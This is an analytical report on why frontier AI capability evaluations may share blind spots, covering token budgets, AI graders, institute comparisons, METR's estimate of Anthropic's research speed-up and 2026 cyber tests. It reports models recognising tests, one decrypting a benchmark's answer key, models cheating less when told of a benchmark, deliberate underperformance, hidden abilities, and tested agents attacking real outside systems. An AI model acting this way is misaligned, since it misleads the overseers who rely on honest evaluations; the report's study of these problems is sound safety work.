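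The inability claims that remain in late 2026 differ in how much of this feedback a model can get. A model planning a novel biological weapon gets none unless somebody does the laboratory work, so a larger budget might add little. AI research, however, involves a lot of code that a model can run and correct. Testing with low budgets is therefore more likely to undermine claims about automated research than claims about novel weapons, though nobody has published the comparison.

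### Attempts and fine-tuning

Even with a generous budget, a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. After ten straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who needed only one success in 50 attempts would almost certainly get it from a model that succeeds one time in ten.

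Evaluators make few attempts at long tasks because each one is expensive. UK AISI made ten on each of the ranges it ran in May. Making few attempts raises the chance of a false negative for every developer, but it is less dangerous as a shared habit than setting a low budget, because one developer's test can miss a capability while another's finds it. If three developers' models each succeed one time in ten and each gets ten attempts, the chance that all three fail every attempt is about 4 per cent. If the budget is too small for the task, all three will certainly fail.

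Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't, as the experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues showed, but outside evaluators usually can't fine-tune a model without its developer's help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The European code of practice asks developers for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model but get almost no background information, while at the highest they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive documentation.

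Developers could reply that criminals using a commercial service can't fine-tune the model freely either. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), matches the test to the access an attacker would have, and mentions testing fine-tuning if the company plans to release the model's weights. It also calls for the highest system settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is a sensible way to estimate ordinary misuse, but it is less adequate if someone steals the weights or if the model has an ability that prompting fails to bring out. When several developers withhold fine-tuning access from outsiders, their evaluators all lose the same means of finding such an ability.

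### Grading the answers

Some tasks can be scored without judgement, because the model either retrieves a hidden string or doesn't. Biology tests more often ask for written answers, which a person or program has to grade. UK AISI writes questions with answers of 100 to 400 words and says that grading can be largely automated. Written answers avoid a weakness of multiple-choice tests, where a model can find the right answer by ruling out the others, but they make the score depend on the grader.

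Automatic graders can reject valid solutions and pass ones that wouldn't work, and the DNA-screening test that Anthropic plans to drop may do both. If a grader wrongly rejects one in five correct solutions, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks will score 48 per cent, and a developer with a cut-off of 50 per cent will wrongly conclude that the model falls short. Every other developer that uses the same grader and cut-off will make the same mistake about a model of similar ability.

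Evaluators increasingly use language models as graders, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors even across companies.

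Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They developed a measure of similarity that accounts for how often accurate models would agree anyway, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They also found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Using a rival company's model as a judge may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

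These shared errors can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. A grader that shares the tested model's misconception will accept a wrong answer, which makes the model look too capable and may lead the developer to add an unnecessary safeguard. A grader may also reject a correct answer because it doesn't understand it, which is more worrying for inability claims. This is most likely when the answer contains a new idea, and claims about novel weapons depend partly on whether models can produce such ideas. Human specialists are better placed to recognise them, though they also disagree with one another.

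A grader may also favour its own family of models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it that they came from either another Claude model or a different company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told they came from Claude. It was the first Anthropic model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, but an effect this small would rarely change a conclusion.

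### Two versions of one virology test

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 contains an accidental experiment on the precision of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has been used on several developers' models. The company had updated its software for the test and published some scores from both the old and new versions.

| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
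| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 3 percentage points on the old version and trailed it by 4 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for judging whether a model can help novices make known weapons. That is right, because all the scores are far above the expert baseline.

The update was meant to let the test use newer models' thinking and effort settings, which affect how much a model reasons before it answers. If its only effect had been to elicit more ability, both scores should have risen, but Opus 5's fell. Some of the change may be chance variation between runs, and some may come from how each model responds to the settings. Two scores per model are too few to separate these explanations.

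The comparison shows that a gap of 3 or 4 points on this test is too small to rank two models reliably, even when the same company runs it. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra is smaller still, at 2 points, and their scores came from separate runs by two companies. The choice of questions also adds uncertainty if the aim is to measure virology skill in general. A model that would get 57 per cent right over a very large number of similar questions could easily score anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent on a set of 300.

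Imprecision of this size matters when a score is near its cut-off. If the cut-off on this test had been 0.57, Opus 5 would have passed and Mythos 5 would have failed on the old version, and the reverse would have happened on the new one. Mythos 5.1 passed the cut-off on one of the long virology tasks by only a point. Scores on that task may be more stable than scores on this test, but a developer would need repeated runs to know.

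The two versions also show that a shared test doesn't always err in the same direction for every model. The update raised one model's score and lowered the other's, so the less accurate version, whichever it is, did not make both models look weaker. A mistake in the answer key would be more likely to affect every model in the same direction.

### Models that recognise the test

A capability test also assumes that the model behaves as it would in an attacker's hands. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine this assumption and make a score too high or too low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives an example of a score that was too high. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This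 inflates its score for web research, though finding and decrypting an answer key is itself an impressive ability.

Models can also underperform deliberately. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 500 transcripts of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 taking biology tests and 300 of the finished model taking cyber tests. An AI grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for underperforming on purpose or considering it. The company calls this a lightweight audit. It examined only the transcripts, not the model's internal activity, so it could have missed anything that left no trace in the text.

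Anthropic reported that, in an audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, based on the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The equivalent figures were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

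The share of transcripts in which the model noticed a test could be higher than 43 per cent, because a model that noticed but did not act on it would score 5 or less. The figure comes from an audit of behaviour, such as honesty and cooperation with misuse, rather than from capability tests, and it does not mean that the model hid ability in 43 per cent of cases. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better, take a risk because it thinks nothing is real, or make some harmless choice differently.

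Outside researchers have begun to measure the effect directly by changing whether a model thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in a single environment, and calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that successive models from one company can respond very differently to the same cue.

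Two larger projects also found effects on how models handle harmful or sensitive requests. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* ran six models about 32,000 times and found that test-like prompts predicted changes in how often they refused. The models' written reasoning was a less reliable guide, so an evaluator can't depend on a model to mention that it suspects a test. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that awareness caused the changes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* went further by locating internal activity associated with test awareness in open-weight models, then strengthening or weakening it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, another account of that study, reports that awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but differently from model to model.

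All developers' models seem likely to become aware that they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this awareness is the default result of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Apollo removed examples that showed awareness from the data for one small training run, but awareness still increased during the run. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was also about as aware as Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. This evidence is limited to a few models, but later models fit the pattern. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than its predecessors that it suspected a test.

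Models may recognise a widely used evaluator more easily than an obscure one. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, when Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called some scenarios classic tests of alignment. Evaluators publish papers and sample tasks so that others can check their work, and this material can end up in every developer's training data. An evaluator that serves the whole industry therefore has a reason to keep some tests private and unlike its published ones, even though this makes them harder for outsiders to check.

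### Faults common to all developers and faults in one model

Whether one fault could undermine several developers' claims at once depends on where it lies and on how differently the models respond to it.

| Fault | Which claims it could affect | Would the errors coincide? |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget too small for the task | All developers whose evaluators use a similar limit | Yes, and the newest models would lose most |
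| Faulty answer key or grading rule | All developers that use the test | Usually |
| AI graders with the same gap in knowledge | All developers, even with different graders | Often, especially on new ideas |
| Evaluation awareness | Probably all developers | Partly, because models respond differently |
| Refusals by public versions | Developers whose testers lack a helpful-only version | Partly, because safeguards differ |
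| Too few attempts | All developers | Only by chance |
| A flawed helpful-only version | One developer, across all of its evaluators | No |
| Prompts or tools that don't suit a model | Mainly that model | No |

A fault that affects only one model is easier to notice, because that model scores unexpectedly badly compared with rivals of similar general ability. Its developer can then try other prompts, replace the tools or check the version. When a fault affects every model, none stands out, and the agreement between their scores may even look like confirmation that the scores are right.

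Comparing developers would therefore not have exposed the low token budgets. UK AISI found the problem by varying the budget for each model and plotting the success rate. If the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the limit is hiding some ability, and an evaluator needs only one model to see this. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one that gives an informative result. Nobody has an equally simple check for awareness or for an AI grader's missing knowledge, because an evaluator can't adjust either as easily as a token limit.

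## When more than one evaluator examines the same model

An evaluator can raise its token limit and see what it missed under the old one, but it can't change its habits as easily. A second team has different habits, so comparing two teams' results on the same model comes closest to directly measuring how much evaluators' judgements depend on one another. Few such comparisons are public, and in most of them the teams had agreed on part of the method beforehand.

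### The British and American tests of 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before each model's release, both institutes had access to it for a limited period and gave the developer their findings. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), each institute ran its own tests on Sonnet, but they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings.

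For cybersecurity, US AISI used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. UK AISI used 47, 32 of them private, and rated their difficulty by the skill a person would need to solve them. Both institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The table compares each new model with the best of the older ones. Its figures come from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

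| Model tested | US: all 40 challenges | UK: apprentice-level challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5%, against 35% | 36%, against 29% |
| o1 | 45%, against 35% | 36%, against 46% |

The institutes disagreed in both exercises about whether the new model was ahead. Most of this disagreement is noise. UK AISI had only 13 or 14 apprentice-level challenges, so ten percentage points amount to little more than one challenge. It also scored the upgraded Sonnet in both exercises, as the new model in the first and as a comparison in the second, and got 36 per cent and then 46. That difference is as large as the one it found between o1 and Sonnet.

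One difference between the American and British results looks real. In the American tests, o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts and another only once. In the British tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, o1 solved nothing that the other models had not. Someone who had only the British results would have concluded that o1 added nothing new in cybersecurity and missed its gains in cryptography.

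The two institutes' tests still had a lot in common. Both ran the models in a similar simple loop, in which the model proposes a command, sees the output and proposes another, and both used the same list of tools. The early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so both institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from errors. If these changes were inadequate, both scores for o1 were too low. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn in the technical report on o1 that their error bars don't account for how much the results would change with a different agent. UK AISI tried only one agent design in each exercise.

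The institutes also agreed that people could get around Sonnet's safeguards. Their shared methods matter much less for this finding, because a successful attack shows that a safeguard is weak no matter who carries it out. Dependence between testers is a problem mainly when both report finding nothing, which is the kind of report used to support an inability claim.

Nobody outside the institutes can make the same comparison for biology, because UK AISI chose not to publish its biological findings for either model. The public has only the American results, and biology is the field where both Anthropic and OpenAI still make inability claims.

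### One joint verdict on Kimi K3

By July 2026 the two institutes had moved from parallel tests to a single set of results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights within days, which would let anyone run the model without the company's safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the release.

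| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 32% | 24% | — |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | — | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, a simulated company network: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in cybersecurity, and the gap is large enough to make that hard to doubt. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for the other models drew on more tasks from several areas.

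A joint assessment like this one counts as one report, no matter how many governments sign it. The institutes did not publish separate scores or say which of them ran which test, so readers can't see whether the two teams ever disagreed. If a fault in the hosting made Kimi K3 look weak, it affected the British and American verdicts equally. Working jointly did let the institutes share the work in a week when time was short, and it gave developers and other governments one answer instead of two to reconcile.

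The institutes have also separately estimated how far trailing models are behind the leading ones. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. CAISI compares the most capable Chinese models with a trend line for American ones. These are slightly different gaps, because some open-weight models are American and a Chinese model can be closed, so any agreement between the two institutes' figures would be partly coincidental.

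Any estimate of the lag in months also depends on how capability is measured. The joint assessment combines results into a scale on which a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a given task half of the time would solve it about 91 per cent of the time if it were 400 points stronger. An evaluator converts a gap in points to months by dividing it by the number of points that leading models gain each month, so errors in either number affect the result. Using a single milestone instead can give almost any lag. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, so on that milestone Kimi K3 was close behind. But the best closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 had not begun to match them at running their own code on ExploitBench's targets.

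### Joint tests by the network, and rivals testing each other

The international network of government institutes has run joint tests since 2024. In the first exercise, institutes used the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that each could run itself. The tests covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and the institutes found that small differences in method changed the scores. A 2025 exercise extended the work to AI agents. Both exercises aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

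Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this design can show whether a result is repeatable but not what the shared tests miss. When two institutes give the same model the same questions and get different scores, the cause must be a setting, the hosting or chance, and they can find it. UK AISI says members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. Once they all use the same settings, their scores will match more closely, even if one of those settings is wrong.

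In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The companies had separate staff and tests, and neither had a commercial reason to flatter the other. Each found faults that a developer might have been slow to publicise in its own models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with misuse, and OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of questions in a test for invented facts.

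Those tests examined how the models tend to behave, so they provide almost no evidence about whether either company's inability claims were sound. They show that rivals can examine each other's models without a government or a shared contractor. A capability test would be harder to arrange, because each company would have to give its competitor a helpful-only version of its model and some idea of how to get the best performance from it.

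### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important case of two evaluators judging the same capability concerns Anthropic's claim that AI has not yet dramatically accelerated its own research. Anthropic and METR have published similar estimates, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no role in its investigation, paraphrases Anthropic's policy in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

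#### What Anthropic and METR measured

Both sides rely on a single score, AECI, which Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, finds how fast scores rose in an earlier period and a later one, and divides the later rate by the earlier. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast in the later period.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. METR compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent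 confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thought the pace had probably doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's position changed with the date and the audience. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the later estimates.

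| When, in 2026 | Where | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report, public version | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | The same report, private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn | System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
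| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 |
| November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not crossed |

The private version of the Risk Report added that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a ratio of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

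#### Why 1.9 supports both answers

A developer that goes by the central estimate of 1.9 can say the model has not crossed the threshold of 2. But that estimate isn't enough if the developer must rule out a crossing, because METR's interval leaves nearly a 40 per cent chance that the true ratio is above 2. This figure assumes the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and it doesn't account for any doubt about the index itself.

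Both companies have used the stricter standard elsewhere, Anthropic for a model's ability to help novices make known weapons and OpenAI for cyberattacks. If Anthropic had applied that standard to AI research, it would have given up the claim. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the research threshold is meant to identify a change that has happened, and that METR agreed in its review that the risk from the July models was low. But METR also described the threshold as an early warning, and an early warning loses much of its value if a company waits until it is sure.

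The policy's wording leaves room for disagreement even when the number is precise. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At that share, AI alone would double the pace only when overall progress reached 2.25 times the old rate. As Cotra describes the policy, however, the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met this lower bar.

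The ratio of 1.9 also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when engineers were already using AI to write code. If AI had already sped up their work, the true ratio is higher. But the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, which may have been above the average rate METR used, and that would make the true ratio lower.

#### How independent was the second opinion?

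METR used Anthropic's index and Anthropic's data, so their similar estimates are weak evidence that either is right. If Anthropic had become better over the year at getting high scores out of its models, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing, and both estimates would include that part. UK AISI's experiments with token limits showed that a test setting can strongly affect the apparent pace of progress.

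The most useful check was METR's recalculation with models from every developer, which lowered the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, exaggerating the recent speed-up, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, making their scores unreliable. Only the first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, so researchers should be able to learn more by investigating which one is right.

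Information about unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, and that the recent unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models can be much stronger. One scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A second evaluator without this information would probably have produced a lower estimate, regardless of its skill. Even METR could not use the unreleased models freely, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

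A fully independent check is hard to find because the research groups borrow each other's measures. Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's method. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated, two of its four measures were its own index and METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Each group adds some information, but if all three reported a speed-up, their reports would amount to fewer than three independent observations.

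METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, which argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A dependent evaluator can still find flaws in a developer's reasoning, even if it can't detect errors in the underlying data.

#### Evidence from researchers' own speed

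Staff reports of how much AI helps them are a different kind of evidence, but they measure something else. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6, and later estimates for Mythos averaged fourfold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that the gains are this large and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. METR (2026) found a similar gap in a survey about AI tools. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work.

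Progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates how much more labour it would take to double the overall pace. Capability grows through better algorithms and larger training runs, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

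That is close to the twelvefold gain some Anthropic staff now report informally. Cotra treats this as support for the doubling, but the support is modest because the estimate is very uncertain and people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. By the same reasoning, the fourfold gain reported for Mythos would have fallen well short of a doubling.

METR's own researchers disagree about such inferences. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR reject the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. Researchers at a single evaluator can therefore disagree more than its published estimate reveals, and readers learn of this only if the organisation lets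 its staff publish their disagreements.

#### What follows for other developers

METR's judgement matters for other developers as well as Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, which used access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to reach conclusions about AI agents working inside those companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR has tested models for several laboratories for years and accepts no payment, though it accepts access and free tokens.

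The figure of 1.9 does not apply to those companies, since each has its own models, computing power and ways of using AI, but METR's methods and judgement carry over from one company to the next. If its staff overestimate how much of a speed-up comes from AI, they are likely to do so at every company they examine, and several developers could then be wrongly judged to have crossed a threshold. If they underestimate it, several developers could keep claiming that their models lack a capability after that has stopped being true.

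Unequal access may lead an evaluator to err only by underestimating the companies that share less. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data. METR may now view companies that show it less much as it viewed Anthropic before the investigation. Two weeks after that report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the research abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. A low estimate from METR could therefore mean slow progress at one company and poor access at another.

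### When experts on one panel disagree

Separate evaluators can also be individuals, like the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1's help at 3, 3 and 0 out of 4. They all used the same model, so the difference in scores can't come from the model alone.

The three may have asked for help with different problems, or have differed in how well they used the model. A chemist who already knows a subject thoroughly may also gain nothing from answers that a colleague from a neighbouring field would find valuable. These explanations would affect the inability claim differently. Poor prompting would mean that the 0 is too low, while unequal expertise would mean that the model helps some attackers much more than others.

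The three ratings have a mean of 2 and a median of 3, but neither figure describes what any group of attackers would get. The high ratings probably deserve more weight, because a user can easily fail to get help from a capable model, while a weak model is unlikely to convince two specialists that it is competent in their field. But the specialists may have been too generous, especially if they rated plans that nobody had tested in a laboratory. The chemists could exchange transcripts and rate each other's sessions to find out whether they disagreed about the model's answers or had received different ones.

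If Anthropic had asked the chemists to agree on a rating before publishing it, readers would have seen a single moderate number. Readers can likewise see only a single moderate conclusion when institutes settle their interpretation together.

### How few separate pairs there are

Two evaluators give the most information when they choose their own methods, test for the same capability and publish before discussing their results with each other. None of these cases meets all three conditions.

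| Comparison | What the testers shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes, 2024 | Agent design and interpretation | Most of the tests |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | The published results | Nothing that outsiders can see |
| The international network | The tests | Staff, hosting and some settings |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The models | Nearly everything, including what they measured |
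| Anthropic and METR on AI research | The index and the internal data | Analysis and judgement |
| Chemists on Mythos 5.1 | The model and the rating scale | Expertise, and perhaps the questions |

Agreement between testers adds little reassurance in these cases, because the testers who agreed usually shared a method. A disagreement shows that at least one tester is mistaken or that they are measuring different things. The American cryptography results and METR's lower figure for all developers were both useful for that reason. Some disagreements are noise, as most of those in 2024 were, so evaluators need enough tasks and attempts to distinguish noise from real differences.

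An experiment could properly measure how much evaluators' errors depend on one another. It could use password-locked models like those Greenblatt and colleagues trained, which have abilities that the researchers know about and the tester doesn't, so the evaluators' findings can be checked. Suppose two evaluators tested the same 50 models with a hidden ability, mixed with others that lacked it, and each missed 10. They would miss about two of the same models if their errors were independent, and all ten if they always failed together. Fifty models would be enough to distinguish these two extremes, although abilities hidden on purpose may not be the ones that evaluators miss in practice.

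## The events of 2026: a lost claim, failed test environments and interrupted access

Nobody has run that experiment, but three sets of events in 2026 help separate some of the possible causes. OpenAI gave up its claim that its models had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability. Over the summer, agents being tested attacked real outside systems. UK AISI then went weeks without full access to some of the strongest new models. Several things changed at once in each case, so these events support weaker conclusions than a planned experiment would.

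### Two rivals level on one set of tests

OpenAI says that in February it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to partner organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own software. By spring, neither company was claiming that its best model was too weak to help an attacker. OpenAI still made the narrower claim that its models were below Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

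UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, using the same 95 short tasks and the same simulated networks. Most of the results below come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| UK AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | GPT-5.4: 52.4%; Opus 4.7: 48.6% |
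| The Last Ones, 32-step network attack: full completions | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower, industrial control system | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |

The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on expert tasks was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. UK AISI's own figures for Mythos Preview varied by more than that. In April it reported a success rate of 73 per cent on expert tasks, 4.4 points above the figure in the later comparison.

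The apparent tie also depended on which version of Mythos Preview the testers had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an internal version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The Decoder had inferred from UK AISI's results that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos so tightly. That inference looked reasonable at the time, but the results came from a single evaluator, which had probably tested the weaker version.

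UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version the institute tested in May completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to settle which was more capable. If two equally capable models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

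The short tasks couldn't settle it either, because both models solved nearly all of them. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Two strong models will get similar scores on tasks this easy, even if one is much stronger.

### Whether the tester explains the jump

Both models scored far ahead of their predecessors, and a fault in UK AISI's testing could in principle have caused that. For example, if the institute had improved its agent software between generations of models, the newer models would have looked stronger than they were. But it gave all the models the same token limit and number of attempts on its advanced tasks, so a change in method is an unlikely explanation.

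Epoch AI's analysis is a better check because most of its evidence came from outside UK AISI. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and only two were UK AISI's. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). UK AISI's simulated networks contributed to the jump, but so did three benchmarks developed by others.

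The fifteen benchmarks are not fully independent of one another. Irregular supplied one and also helped build UK AISI's advanced tasks, and developers ran several of the others themselves. But a single fault could explain the whole jump only if it affected academic, commercial and government tests, and no known dependency spans all three.

Models have been improving at similar rates on cyber tasks and software engineering. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it found a doubling time of 4.2 months when it applied the same kind of analysis to METR's software engineering results. UK AISI thinks hacking ability is growing as a by-product of better reasoning, coding and autonomy, which would explain why rival companies' models improved within weeks of each other.

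The evidence for a sudden advance is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in judging which ones were real and serious.

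### How OpenAI's claim fell

OpenAI's remaining cyber claim failed in August, when the company announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High. UK AISI had stopped a set of cyber evaluations on 28 July, ten days before the announcement, after an incident in its own laboratory, so the timing could suggest that OpenAI had lost a tester.

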